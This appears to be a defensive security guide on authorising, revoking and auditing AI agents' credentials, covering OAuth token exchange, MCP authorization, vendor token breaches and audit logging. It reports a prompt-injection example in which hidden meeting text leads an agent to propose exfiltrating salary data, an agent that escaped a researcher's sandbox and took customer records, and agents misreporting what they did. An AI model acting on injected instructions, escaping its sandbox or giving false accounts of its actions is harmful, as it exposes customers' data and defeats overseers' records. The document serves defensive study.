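RFC 8693 requires a service to base its access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the file store can record that the support agent took part but may not refuse the call for that reason. If the company discovers that the support agent is compromised, the authorization server has to stop issuing tokens for work that came through that agent.

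The standard also allows the new token to be narrower without requiring it. To guarantee that authority only shrinks, the authorization server needs a rule such as

$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}} \cap R \cap L$$

where *P* is the set of permissions in a token, *R* is what the second agent requests, and *L* is the most the company allows that agent to have. In the example, the old token permits reading invoices and contracts. If the invoice agent requests permission to read and delete invoices, and its own limit is reading invoices, the only permission common to all three sets is reading invoices. The new token should also expire no later than the old one.

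This is easy when both tokens are for the file store. It is harder if the invoice agent needs a separate archive, because each service defines its own scopes. Somebody has to decide whether "archive:read" at one service is narrower than "invoices:read" at another, and a mistake could widen the agent's access even though every token appears to follow the rule.

Several drafts would make the chain easier to verify. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) has the authorization server sign a record of each handover and add it to the token, so that a service can trace the current agent's authority back to a person's approval. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar chain as a general addition to OAuth. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) combines shrinking delegation with tokens that only the intended sender can use.

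### Tying a token to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds one in a log file or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction. Tying the token to a cryptographic key makes a copy useless by itself, because the sender must also prove that it holds the key.

One method relies on mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity with a certificate, as only the server does in an ordinary encrypted web connection. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token, and the file store accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. This works well between two programs that connect directly. But many companies put a proxy or load balancer in front of their services, which ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one. The file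 store can't check the original certificate unless the proxy reliably forwards its details.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) puts the proof in the request instead. For each call, the agent's software uses its private key to sign a short message that includes the type of request, the address and the time. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, so the file store can check that the signature and the token belong together. The proof still works when the request passes through a proxy. The file store has to reject old or repeated proofs, because someone who captured a whole request might otherwise send it again.

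Both methods address stolen tokens, but they don't help when a hidden instruction misleads the model, because the agent's own software has the key and will sign the harmful call like any other.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many of the support agent's tools may run behind MCP servers, but an operator can't assume that these servers check tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version released in July, makes authorization optional. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow its rules if they use authorization. Local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same computer should instead take their credentials from that computer's settings.

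When a web-based server uses these rules, the client must say which server it wants a token for, and that server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. The client must send the token with every request, but never in the web address, where ordinary logs could record it.

The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the vendor's MCP server updates the company's tickets, the agent presents a token for the MCP server, which needs a different token for the ticket system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the second token to come from the ticket system's authorization server.

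Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If one token works everywhere, an agent can bypass the MCP server's limits by calling the ticket system directly, and an attacker who compromises one service can use the token at others. Passing tokens through also makes the logs misleading, since the ticket system may attribute a request to an identity other than the server that sent it.

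The ban doesn't specify whose name goes in the second token. An MCP server could comply by using one shared account for every request, but the ticket system's log would then show only the server's name, not Maria's or the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that tools use token exchange here, which can preserve both Maria's name and the agent's. MCP has no built-in delegation chain, as Inckot points out, so the company should ask its vendor to show what the ticket system receives.

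A user's consent can also end up covering agents they didn't mean to approve. Some MCP servers act as a proxy to another service and use a single identity for all the agents behind them. If that service has stored Maria's approval of the proxy, it may not prompt her again when a different agent connects through it. MCP's rules require such proxies to get separate consent for each agent that registers itself.

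MCP adds permissions less strictly than the temporary access that Parkinson and colleagues recommend. When a token's scope is too narrow for an operation, the server should reply with the permissions needed. The client should then request those permissions along with the ones it requested before. This avoids repeated interruptions, but a token can accumulate permissions over a long task. The operator can limit this by starting each ticket with a fresh token that has only the basic scope.

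In a company, asking every employee to approve every connection also leads to hurried approvals. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension lets administrators set access rules in the system where they already manage employees' logins. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the extension builds on an IETF draft and automates the token exchanges without showing each user a consent screen. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* identifies the extension as Okta's Cross App Access method under a new name. Central rules suit the support company, where Maria has no special knowledge of which tools are safe. However, her name in a token may then reflect an administrator's decision, so it shouldn't count as evidence that she personally approved an action.

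### Where the standards stand in late 2026

RFC 8693 is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules. Most of the IETF's work specific to agents is still in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire within six months. The IETF warns readers to cite them only as work in progress.

An IETF working group on software identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with the group's own version, which is also a draft. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, applies the same framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent would have an identifier that the platform never gives to another agent. The company could then distinguish its support agent from the refunds agent even if the same vendor hosts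 both.

Other proposals overlap and are less settled. The April version of McGuinness's draft on naming the acting party expired on 1 November. A June version of *OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) expires on 8 December. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) is a July draft intended to combine several extensions, including evidence of consent and delegation through more than one agent. Outside the IETF, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two working-group drafts in June, one on actions that need approval before a policy can allow them and the other on authorizing MCP tools.

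The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that NIST staff published as a draft in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing that describes the demonstration as planned. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, calls the project "potential" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" means AI). Neither the concept paper nor a demonstration would be a standard that a vendor could comply with.

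Companies can already buy products that manage agents' identities. One of them, Microsoft Entra Agent ID, gives agents identities in the directory service that many companies use for employees' accounts. Inckot also lists token exchange from Okta's Auth0 and delegation features from Google, and sees vendors moving towards short-lived tokens and explicit delegation. A directory entry makes it easier to see which agents exist and to switch one off, but it doesn't change how an outside ticket system interprets a token. The company therefore still has to run its test with Maria's payment permission.

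### Can a scope express what the task is for?

People disagree about whether agents need anything beyond this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that they don't need a fundamentally new model of identity. The July changes to MCP address problems such as finding the right authorization server, checking who issued a response and keeping access during a long job. Companies had all of these problems with ordinary software, and OAuth already had solutions. Tabata expects agents to make long-running access more common, and advises organisations to apply their established practices consistently.

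Inckot objects that a token doesn't record why the user granted it. In his example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails, and the agent's token covers the whole email service. The agent can then use the same token to send a message, and nothing in OAuth prevents it. A read-only token would have blocked the message, which weakens the example. The problem is greater when a job requires permission to both read and send, as the support agent's does.

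Suppose the agent is answering ticket 5102 and emails the customer's invoice to a different customer. The token is genuine and current, its audience is the mail system, and its scope includes sending email. The token names the right agent, and the agent's software has signed the request with the right key. Every check succeeds because none compares the recipient with the ticket.

A separate scope for each ticket would mean 400 new ones a day, and the mail system would have to look up what each one meant. Kasselman and colleagues describe a more practical tool, the transaction token, which carries details such as an amount and can't authorise a transaction with different details. It helps prevent changes as a request passes between the parts of a service. But it wouldn't correct an agent's wrong choice of recipient, because the token would only keep that address from being changed later.

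The *Agent Operation Authorization* draft proposes a way to include more of the user's purpose in the authorization. In its example, a shopper asks an agent to add something cheap to a basket on the night of 11 November. The agent turns this into a proposed rule with a limit of $50 and a deadline of 23:59. The authorization server shows the shopper the proposal, records what it displayed and when the shopper approved it, and issues a token linked to the rule. The shop then enforces the rule on each request.

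This would prevent a $500 purchase and help settle a later argument about what the shopper agreed to, but the agent could still choose a useless item for $49. The agent also writes the proposal, so the protection depends on the shopper noticing if the agent has turned "cheap" into the wrong price limit.

Kasselman and colleagues want to build on existing standards, but their draft leaves out how to translate a task into permissions. Tabata's argument is therefore convincing for identity, and the company has no reason to wait for new standards before giving the agent its own credentials and using token exchange for Maria's requests. Inckot's objection applies to the content of each action, which the enforcement point has to check against facts that aren't in the token, such as the customer's address in the ticket system.

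## Managing the tokens a vendor holds

The vendor that runs the support agent has other customers, and its software has to act for all of them without waiting for anyone to sign in, so the vendor may store working credentials for every customer on its own servers. If it serves 300 companies, and each has connected a file store, a ticket system and a mailbox, those servers hold 900 credentials. A thief who copies them can enter all 900 systems without attacking any of the companies directly.

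### The Salesloft Drift thefts

This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of clients, sales and support cases. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

The intrusion began months before the thefts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March through June and downloaded material from its code repositories. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

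The thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Larsen said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", and 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that they were affected. The figure of 700 is best read as an estimate of how many organisations the thieves could have reached. Another Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had made it possible to obtain the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

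The thieves then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain passwords because customers sometimes paste them into requests for help. Permission to read cases can therefore lead to access to a customer's own systems, although at that point Google's incident-response firm had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its investigations. If one in a thousand of the support company's 100,000 tickets contains a password, a token that can read tickets exposes 100 passwords, and the company could not tell this from the token's scope.

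Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Salesloft had told customers who did not use the Salesforce connection that the incident did not affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email connection, on 9 August, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer who relied on the first announcement would have had no reason to check its email before then. Google revoked the email tokens and disabled the connection, and Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

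The intruders deleted the query jobs they had run in Salesforce, but this did not affect the logs, so customers could still search them for signs of what data had left their accounts.

The thieves presented Drift's tokens directly to Salesforce, so their requests never passed through Drift's model or the rest of the vendor's software. Neither a model that resisted every prompt injection nor checks in that software would have stopped them. A thief with the support agent's token could likewise exceed its limit of 12 invoices per ticket if only the vendor's code enforced that limit.

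### A vendor the employer never hired

A 2026 breach at Context.ai affected Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies and was not a Context customer. Context's AI Office Suite, released in June 2025, let users' agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings apparently permitted. In March 2026, Context found an intruder in its AWS environment, informed one customer and shut the environment down. According to *Security Update* (2026), Context learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too.

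According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then decrypted some customers' environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep keys and passwords. Vercel says these variables were not marked as "sensitive". It advised the affected customers to replace their credentials, and later found a small number of other compromised accounts by searching its logs more widely. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after its first bulletin.

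Shutting down Context's servers prevented further theft from them, but a copied token works from any computer until the service that issued it stops accepting it. A review of Vercel's suppliers would have missed the connection to Context because the two companies had no contract. Only the list of applications with access to Vercel's Google accounts could have revealed it.

Arcade, which sells authorisation software for agents, blames the common practice of storing broad, long-lived tokens on vendors' servers. That explanation suits its business, but the two companies' disclosures largely support it. Vercel could also have limited the damage by preventing an employee from granting so much access.

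Security companies are also exposed in this way. In June 2026, an intruder reached customers' Salesforce data through the integration systems of Klue, a market-intelligence company (Millward, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, 2026). At least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach had affected them (Poireault, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, 2026).

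### Why tokens outlast passwords, jobs and contracts

Wes (2026) warns in *The account stealing your data may not be human* that a token can keep working after someone resets the password and the second login factor. A password proves who someone is when they sign in, but the service keeps a separate record of the access it has granted, and changing the password doesn't necessarily change that record.

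Suppose Maria, on the billing team, connects the agent to a file store that issues one-hour access tokens and a refresh token with no expiry date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on the refresh token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, 09:00 | Maria approves the connection | The vendor receives it, along with an access token that expires at 10:00 |
| 1 September, 10:00 | The access token expires | The vendor's software uses the refresh token to get another, without involving Maria |
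| 15 September | Maria changes her password | None |
| 30 September | A thief copies the vendor's stored credentials | The thief can now use it too |
| 16 October | Maria leaves, and the company disables her login | None, because this file store keeps its own record of what she approved |
| 31 October | The vendor's contract ends | None |
| 1 December, 14:00 | An administrator revokes the connection at the file store | It stops working, but the latest access token may last until nearly 15:00 |

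The thief has access for 62 days, even though no access token lasts longer than an hour. The thief may also need the key that the vendor's software uses to prove its identity, but a vendor that keeps the key and the tokens on the same servers can lose both at once.

Services handle these events differently. Some cancel certain tokens after a password change, and some refuse to renew a token once an employee's account is disabled. The company should test how each service behaves. The end of a contract has no technical effect until somebody acts on it.

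Limiting the refresh token's life to 30 days would help, because it would expire on 1 October, a day after the theft, but Maria would have to approve the connection again every month. Some authorization servers instead replace the refresh token each time the software uses it. If the vendor and a thief both have copies, one of them will eventually present an old token, which the server can treat as a sign of theft.

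When the support agent works under its own identity, as it does for most tickets, it doesn't need a refresh token. Instead, it uses a long-lived key to obtain access tokens. Like a refresh token, a stolen key works until someone disables or replaces it.

### Connections from personal AI accounts

Maria might also connect her own AI assistant to her work files. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), an article that promotes identity controls for such assistants, lists several ways to do this. She could approve an OAuth request, save her work password in the assistant's browser, give it a long-lived key, or run it on her laptop, where it may be able to read whatever she can.

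If Maria connects the assistant to her work Google account through OAuth, her employer's administrator can see the application's name, how many employees use it and which Google services it has requested, according to Google. The administrator can also block it. But employees can connect any third-party application by default, so the administrator may learn of it only afterwards, and the details typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear. A saved password is harder to detect because the assistant's activity looks like Maria's. In either case, her employer doesn't control her personal AI account and can't sign her out of it.

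Thieves took over some Claude accounts in the summer of 2026. In late August, Anthropic emailed users whose computers appeared to have infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login cookies. A login cookie keeps a browser signed in, so a thief who copies one doesn't need the password or the second login factor, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*.

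Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* quotes an email in which Anthropic said that a thief had used stolen sessions to consume the victims' usage allowances. Anthropic said it had no reason to believe that the malware was related to Claude. The case isn't evidence that anyone broke into Anthropic, stole files through Claude's connections to other services or reached an employer's systems. However, a stolen session on an account connected to work files might also give access to those files.

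On 2 August, a Telegram channel released data from 5,871 infected computers. Okta examined the data and found 561 distinct Anthropic login tokens, of which 164 had not expired. Of the 9,829 Google tokens, 9,213 had not expired. These counts cover both personal and work accounts, and an unexpired token may not work if the provider has cancelled it.

Anthropic signed the affected users out, which cancelled the stolen sessions, but warned that this did not remove the malware. Logging out may also leave some credentials active. Anthropic has separate instructions for logging out of Claude on all devices and for removing the tokens that Claude Code uses. If Maria's account is connected to the company's file store, the company should also revoke that connection at the file store.

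Company-managed accounts give administrators more control. Winsome Marketing (2026) reports that in June Anthropic began letting administrators manage Claude's connections through their company's login system, starting with Okta. This feature doesn't help with Maria's personal account. The support company could block all applications it hasn't approved, and Google lets employees request access to a blocked one. The company should review those requests quickly, since an employee who waits weeks may give the assistant her password instead.

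### Where to keep the credentials

The support company can leave its credentials with the vendor, keep them in its own vault, or use a broker. A vault stores credentials and releases them to approved software. A broker keeps the credentials and makes the call itself, so neither the agent nor the vendor receives them.

| Where the secret is | What a thief gets by breaking into the vendor | What a misled agent can still do |
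|---|---|---|
| The vendor's store | Working credentials for every customer | Anything that its tools and the credential allow |
| The company's vault | Any secrets the vendor has received that still work, and possibly the vendor's access to the vault | The same |
| A broker run by the company | A credential for the broker, which works only for calls that the broker permits | Any call that the broker permits |

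Leaving credentials with the vendor requires the least work, and a careful vendor can encrypt them and store each customer's separately. But the vendor's software must decrypt the credentials to use them, so an intruder who controls that software may be able to decrypt them too.

A vault lets the company cut off future access, but it can't take back a secret the vendor has already copied. It works best when it issues a new, short-lived credential for each job. The company also has to protect the credential that opens the vault.

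The design of the vault affects what a break-in exposes. In November 2026, an attacker used an employee's GitHub account to put malicious code into the backend systems of the password manager company 1Password (2026), and copied some customers' names and email addresses. 1Password says that customers' vault contents remained safe, and that it does not have the passwords and secret keys that protect them. An agent's vault can't work in quite the same way if it has to open at night without a person, because some program must then hold the means to unlock it. An attacker who controls that program can get the secrets.

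A broker offers the best protection against the Drift type of theft because the vendor has no Salesforce or file-store token to lose, but the benefit depends on the broker's rules. If it forwards every request, a thief with the vendor's credential can read all 240,000 invoices without seeing the company's key. If it forwards only requests that match an open ticket, and 400 customers each have one open, the thief can reach at most 4,800 invoices, or 2% of the total. A misled agent could still misuse any call that the rules allow.

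The broker is also a tempting target, because it holds all the company's secrets and handles the data passing through it. If it fails, the agent stops. An outside firm that runs brokers for many customers recreates the original problem of keeping everyone's credentials in one store. Adding another company in the middle does not necessarily protect the tokens either. Context's suite used a third party's service to act in users' applications, and the intruder still probably obtained tokens.

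A small broker in front of the file store and the mail system is worth the effort for the support company. It can be the same gateway that checks the agent's identity and looks up the ticket. A company without the staff to run a broker could leave the credentials with the vendor, but should ask for short lifetimes and make sure the file store itself limits what each credential can reach.

### Cutting off access

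The company needs a way to cancel its credentials quickly, wherever it keeps them. The following procedure covers a suspected theft; ending a contract requires further steps.

1. List every grant. Administrators should search each service for applications, service accounts and keys connected to the vendor, including those that employees approved themselves. Because Google's list can be up to 48 hours out of date, they should also ask the vendor and the staff who use the agent.
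2. Revoke access at the service that issued it. Deleting the agent from the vendor's control panel may leave a copied token working. The administrator should cancel the refresh token and, where possible, current access tokens, or disable the agent's own identity.
3. Block the application. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out that revoking a token removes an application's access, but an employee can grant it again.
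4. Replace shared keys and any other secrets the thief could have read. The company should create a new key, move legitimate programs to it and cancel the old one. If a thief may already be using the old key, cancelling it comes first, even if those programs stop.
5. Make a harmless call with the old credential, such as reading a dummy invoice, and confirm that the service refuses it.
6. Record how long it took until the last old credential stopped working.

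The company can't assume the vendor will do all of this. After the Drift thefts, Salesloft handled the OAuth connections but asked customers who had connected other services with API keys to cancel and replace those keys themselves, according to The Hacker News. Customers may also need to replace keys for AI models. A 2026 breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed such keys for 1.4% of its users, according to *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026).

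Closing an account too early can also leave secrets exposed. Vercel warned customers to replace their secrets before deleting their projects or accounts, because a stolen database password still works after the Vercel account is deleted. Similarly, the support company should search its tickets for passwords and ask the affected customers to change them.

### A revocation drill

A drill can reveal missing grants and slow revocation before a real theft. The support company should create a test connection with the same settings as the real one, but with access only to a dummy invoice. A small program reads the invoice every minute with the current access token. A second program reads the same invoice with an unrelated credential, so that staff don't mistake a file-store outage for a successful revocation.

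A drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The security lead announces a pretend theft at the vendor |
| 10:12 | Staff finish listing the vendor's connections |
| 10:20 | An administrator revokes the test connection and blocks the test application |
| 10:21 | The test program requests a new access token, and the authorization server refuses |
| 11:05 | The old access token, issued at 10:06, still opens the dummy invoice |
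| 11:06 | The token expires, and the file store refuses the call |

The administrator finished at 10:20, but access continued until 66 minutes after the announcement. In this example, the file store checks the token's signature and expiry time without checking with the authorization server for revocation. If access tokens lasted five minutes, access would end by 10:25. The company could also have the file store check with the authorization server on every call, which would slow each call slightly and make the file store depend on that server.

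Staff should also record what else stops working. ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service companies, disabled seven application identities and suspended its Cloud Backup service after attackers entered Microsoft 365 accounts, according to The Hacker News' *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). An administrator may hesitate to disable a shared service account without knowing what else depends on it. This is another reason to give the agent its own identity. Once the test connection works as expected, the company should repeat the drill with the real connection at a quiet hour, with employees ready to answer tickets.

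Fast revocation helps only after somebody has noticed the theft. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known use of the stolen tokens and their revocation for Salesforce. Revoking them an hour sooner would have made little difference to customers whose data was taken on the first day. Their losses depended much more on what data the tokens gave access to and whether anyone was watching for unusual exports.

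## Recording each action so that it can be traced

To notice an unusual export, or investigate one afterwards, a company needs a record of what the agent did and how its credentials were used. An audit log is a record of actions kept for later examination. A good log lets somebody who wasn't there work out what changed and when, who asked for it, which agent acted, under what authority, and whether the company's rules allowed it.

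Suppose a customer complains in March that the support desk emailed her invoice to a stranger in December. The employee who investigates may have joined in January, and the vendor may have changed the model since December. The investigator has to rely on what the company and its vendor recorded at the time, because repeating the request can't establish what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an agent can act differently on an identical prompt.

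### One entry, field by field

On 1 December 2026, the support agent replies on ticket 5102 and attaches invoice 884. A complete entry for that email could look like this:

| Field | Entry for this email | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:22:06 UTC, 1 December 2026 | The order of events, and which rules were in force |
| Shared identifier | Run 7314, call 4 | Which entries in other logs concern the same action |
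| Agent | support-agent | Which program acted |
| User | Nobody signed in; the request came from ticket 5102 | Who asked, and how sure the company can be of that |
| Role | Ticket support | The most that the company lets this agent do |
| Scope | Send replies | What the credential permitted on this call |
| Tool | Reply to the person who opened the ticket | The kind of action |
| Arguments | Ticket 5102, invoice 884, message text held as item 90211 | Exactly what the model requested |
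| Resource | Support mailbox; customer 7731 | Which system and whose data the action involved |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 6: recipient and invoice match the ticket's account | Whether the rules permitted it, and which rule applied |
| Approval | Not required | Whether a person agreed, and who |
| Result | Mail system accepted it as message 20418 | Whether the action took place |

Most of these fields appear in Microsoft's recommendations for agents. Surapani and colleagues add the tool's inputs and outputs, the rule that matched, and the state of any delegation at the time of the call. If the agent's token names both the agent and an employee, the software can copy the agent and user fields from it.

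Role and scope need separate fields because they can differ. The agent's role covers replies, notes and ticket closures, but the credential for this call permitted only replies. The log should also keep the role and rule as they stood on 1 December. If it only links to "rule 6" and somebody rewrites that rule in January, the investigator will judge the old email by the new rule.

The log also needs separate fields for the decision and the result, since the mail system can reject a message that the enforcement point allowed. It is safest to record the decision before making the call and add the result afterwards in a second entry. If the software crashes between the two, an investigator who finds a decision without a result will know to check whether the email went out.

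When a person has to approve an action, the log should contain the request as well as the answer. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, an article by Auth0, which sells identity software, recommends recording when the agent asked and whether the person approved, refused or let the request expire. For a $180 refund, the entry should identify Maria, the exact amount and the card she approved, because a note that "a manager approved" could refer to some other refund.

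Refused calls belong in the log too. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden request for the user's salary details. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then to email an outside address, and the enforcement point refuses both calls because the user asked only for a summary and the proposals came from untrusted text. The log records the rule that applied and the sources that influenced each proposal. If it held only completed actions, nobody would learn of the attack, and the user could not challenge a mistaken refusal.

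### What the model's reply leaves out

Some operators keep only the conversation as a record. Microsoft describes this kind of log as "an audit trail that looks present but is useless for forensics". For ticket 5102, the only record of the action might be the sentence "I've sent you a copy of your invoice." The agent could have written that after attaching another customer's invoice, after the mail system rejected the call, or without calling the email tool. The sentence also doesn't show which credential the agent used, which rule applied or whether anyone approved the action.

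Asking an agent to explain its actions adds less than it seems to, because the agent may cite a document that it didn't use, or act on a remembered item that it never mentions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do, and distinguishes links that the surrounding software recorded as they happened, links that a person or model inferred later, and links that the agent merely declared. An agent's stated reason for sending an email is a declared link. It is still worth keeping as a clue if the log labels it as the agent's own account.

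### Three logs of the same email

The vendor's agent platform, the enforcement point and the mail system can each log the email, and each log has gaps that another can fill.

| Where the record arises | What it covers | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | The customer's message, the text the model read, each call it proposed, and its final answer | Calls made with a stolen credential; what the mail system really did | The vendor |
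| Enforcement point | Proposed calls, the facts checked, and the decision | Much of what led the model to make the call; any call that took another route | The vendor or the company, depending on who runs it |
| Changed system | Actions that took effect, and the credential used for each | Calls refused earlier; usually the ticket and the reason | The company, or the firm that hosts its mail |

The most essential log is the one kept by the system that an action changes. The thieves who used Drift's tokens sent their requests straight to Salesforce, so only logs on the Salesforce side could contain them. But this kind of log can't show why an agent acted, such as why it sent a message through a mail system.

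The vendor's software gives every job a run number and every call within it a call number so that the logs can be joined. The enforcement point copies both numbers into its log entries and, where it can, passes them to the system that carries out the action. Auth0 recommends using the same identifier for approval requests as well. Software rather than the model should generate these numbers, because a misled model could reuse one from a legitimate job.

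Many older systems have nowhere to put an outside identifier. In that case, the enforcement point can record the number that the mail system returns, and the investigator can join the logs from that end:

| Time (UTC) | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:22:05 | Agent platform | Run 7314, call 4: the model asks to reply on ticket 5102 with invoice 884 |
| 14:22:06 | Enforcement point | Run 7314, call 4: allowed under rule 6 |
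| 14:22:07 | Mail system | Message 20418 sent to customer 7731 with one attachment |
| 14:22:07 | Enforcement point | Run 7314, call 4: result is message 20418 |

Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time and credential. The agent makes 1,600 calls a day, or one every 54 seconds on average. If the mail system's clock is 90 seconds fast, the investigator could match an email to the wrong call, and the problem is worse in busy hours. The company should therefore keep its systems' clocks synchronised even if it uses identifiers, since some entries will arrive without one.

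Joining the logs can expose problems that no single log would show. An email in the mail system with no matching decision suggests that somebody bypassed the enforcement point or stole the credential. A decision with no email suggests a failed delivery. If the agent told the customer it had sent an invoice and the mail system has no such message, the agent was wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this sort of comparison between an agent's reports and system logs, using monitoring systems that are independent of one another.

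The company can test its records before it needs them. Each month, an employee who doesn't work with the agent could pick five emails from the mail system and use the records to reconstruct how each came to be sent. If she can't find who asked for one of them, the records are missing a field.

### What WorkOS learned from the other side

A breach at WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, shows how much can depend on records held by someone else. On 30 October 2026, the company noticed unusually many queries to its customer-relationship system and traced them to an internal sales tool. Three days later it published its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), which listed the kinds of data involved and reported that the intruder had used an AI-assisted framework for attacking systems. The bulletin did not identify the intruder or give a motive.

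A security researcher then contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. According to the company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher had been running security benchmarks with an agent that left its isolated test environment. The researcher supplied request details, timestamps and other traces of the activity, and WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched them to the company's logs.

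That match is good evidence that the researcher's agent made the requests, but it doesn't show what happened to the data afterwards. WorkOS has only the researcher's word that nobody else received a copy and that the researcher deleted the data. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) points out that the account of an unintended escape also comes from the researcher.

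According to the update, the first confirmed access was on 25 October. No one noticed until five days later, when an employee spotted unusual activity in a connected system. By then the bulk retrieval was over. The logs helped WorkOS reconstruct the breach, but its monitoring had not raised an alert in time. The support company could set an alert for any ticket on which the agent's credential opens more than 12 invoices, because no legitimate ticket should require that.

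The support company could also be in the researcher's position if a website owner complains about strange requests. The company would then need its agent's records to find out whether the agent sent them and which ticket it was working on.

### Recording what led to an action

A list of calls in order can leave the cause of a mistake unclear. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, represents a job as a trace made up of spans, each covering one timed operation. The trace for ticket 5102 might have one span for reading the invoice and another for sending the email, both inside a span for the whole job. A common format like this makes it easier to combine records from different vendors.

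Wang and colleagues consider traces and spans a useful foundation but find that they don't fully cover information specific to agents, such as the reasons given for a tool call, items in memory, and messages between agents. PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium, covers a different part of the problem. It can express that an email came from a particular tool call, that the call used a particular invoice, and that one agent acted on behalf of another. Surapani and colleagues note that following the "acted on behalf of" links back from an action shows the chain of delegation.

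Neither format shows which earlier steps caused a later one. Suppose the agent reads a customer's message, opens a help page and then attaches the wrong invoice. The help page came before the mistake but may not have contributed to it. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of influence as something to infer, for instance by replaying the job without the page and checking whether the agent makes the same choice. Each suspected source needs its own replay, and probably several, because the agent's choices vary between runs. Replays are possible only if the company kept the text the model read.

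The survey found few formats that combine reasoning, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and changes to outside systems. None of the 25 benchmark entries in its catalogue tests the whole chain. A vendor's promise of "full traceability" therefore has no agreed meaning, so the support company should ask for a sample export and try to trace one email through it.

Ordinary tracing may also leave out many calls, because engineers often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample works well for finding slow operations. But if the vendor keeps one trace in ten, the company will have records of about 160 of the day's 1,600 calls, and the call that a customer complains about will probably not be among them.

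### Complete logs that don't identify anyone

Suppose the vendor uses one account for the support agent, a nightly report and a clean-up program that its engineers run by hand. One morning, 300 tickets have the wrong status. The ticket system correctly logged all 300 changes, with the time and the old and new values, but every entry gives the same account name. The vendor therefore can't tell from the log whether the agent, the report or an engineer running the clean-up program made the changes.

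Microsoft describes investigations that stall for this reason, with plenty of logs but no coherent system of identities behind them. Joining the logs might help a little. If 180 of the changes match log entries from the agent's enforcement point, the agent probably made those, but the remaining 120 could have come from either of the other two programs or from a thief.

Even when an agent has its own identity, the log may not show who asked it to act. Surapani and colleagues found that in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents, every call can be traced to the agent's role, but nothing identifies the human sponsor.

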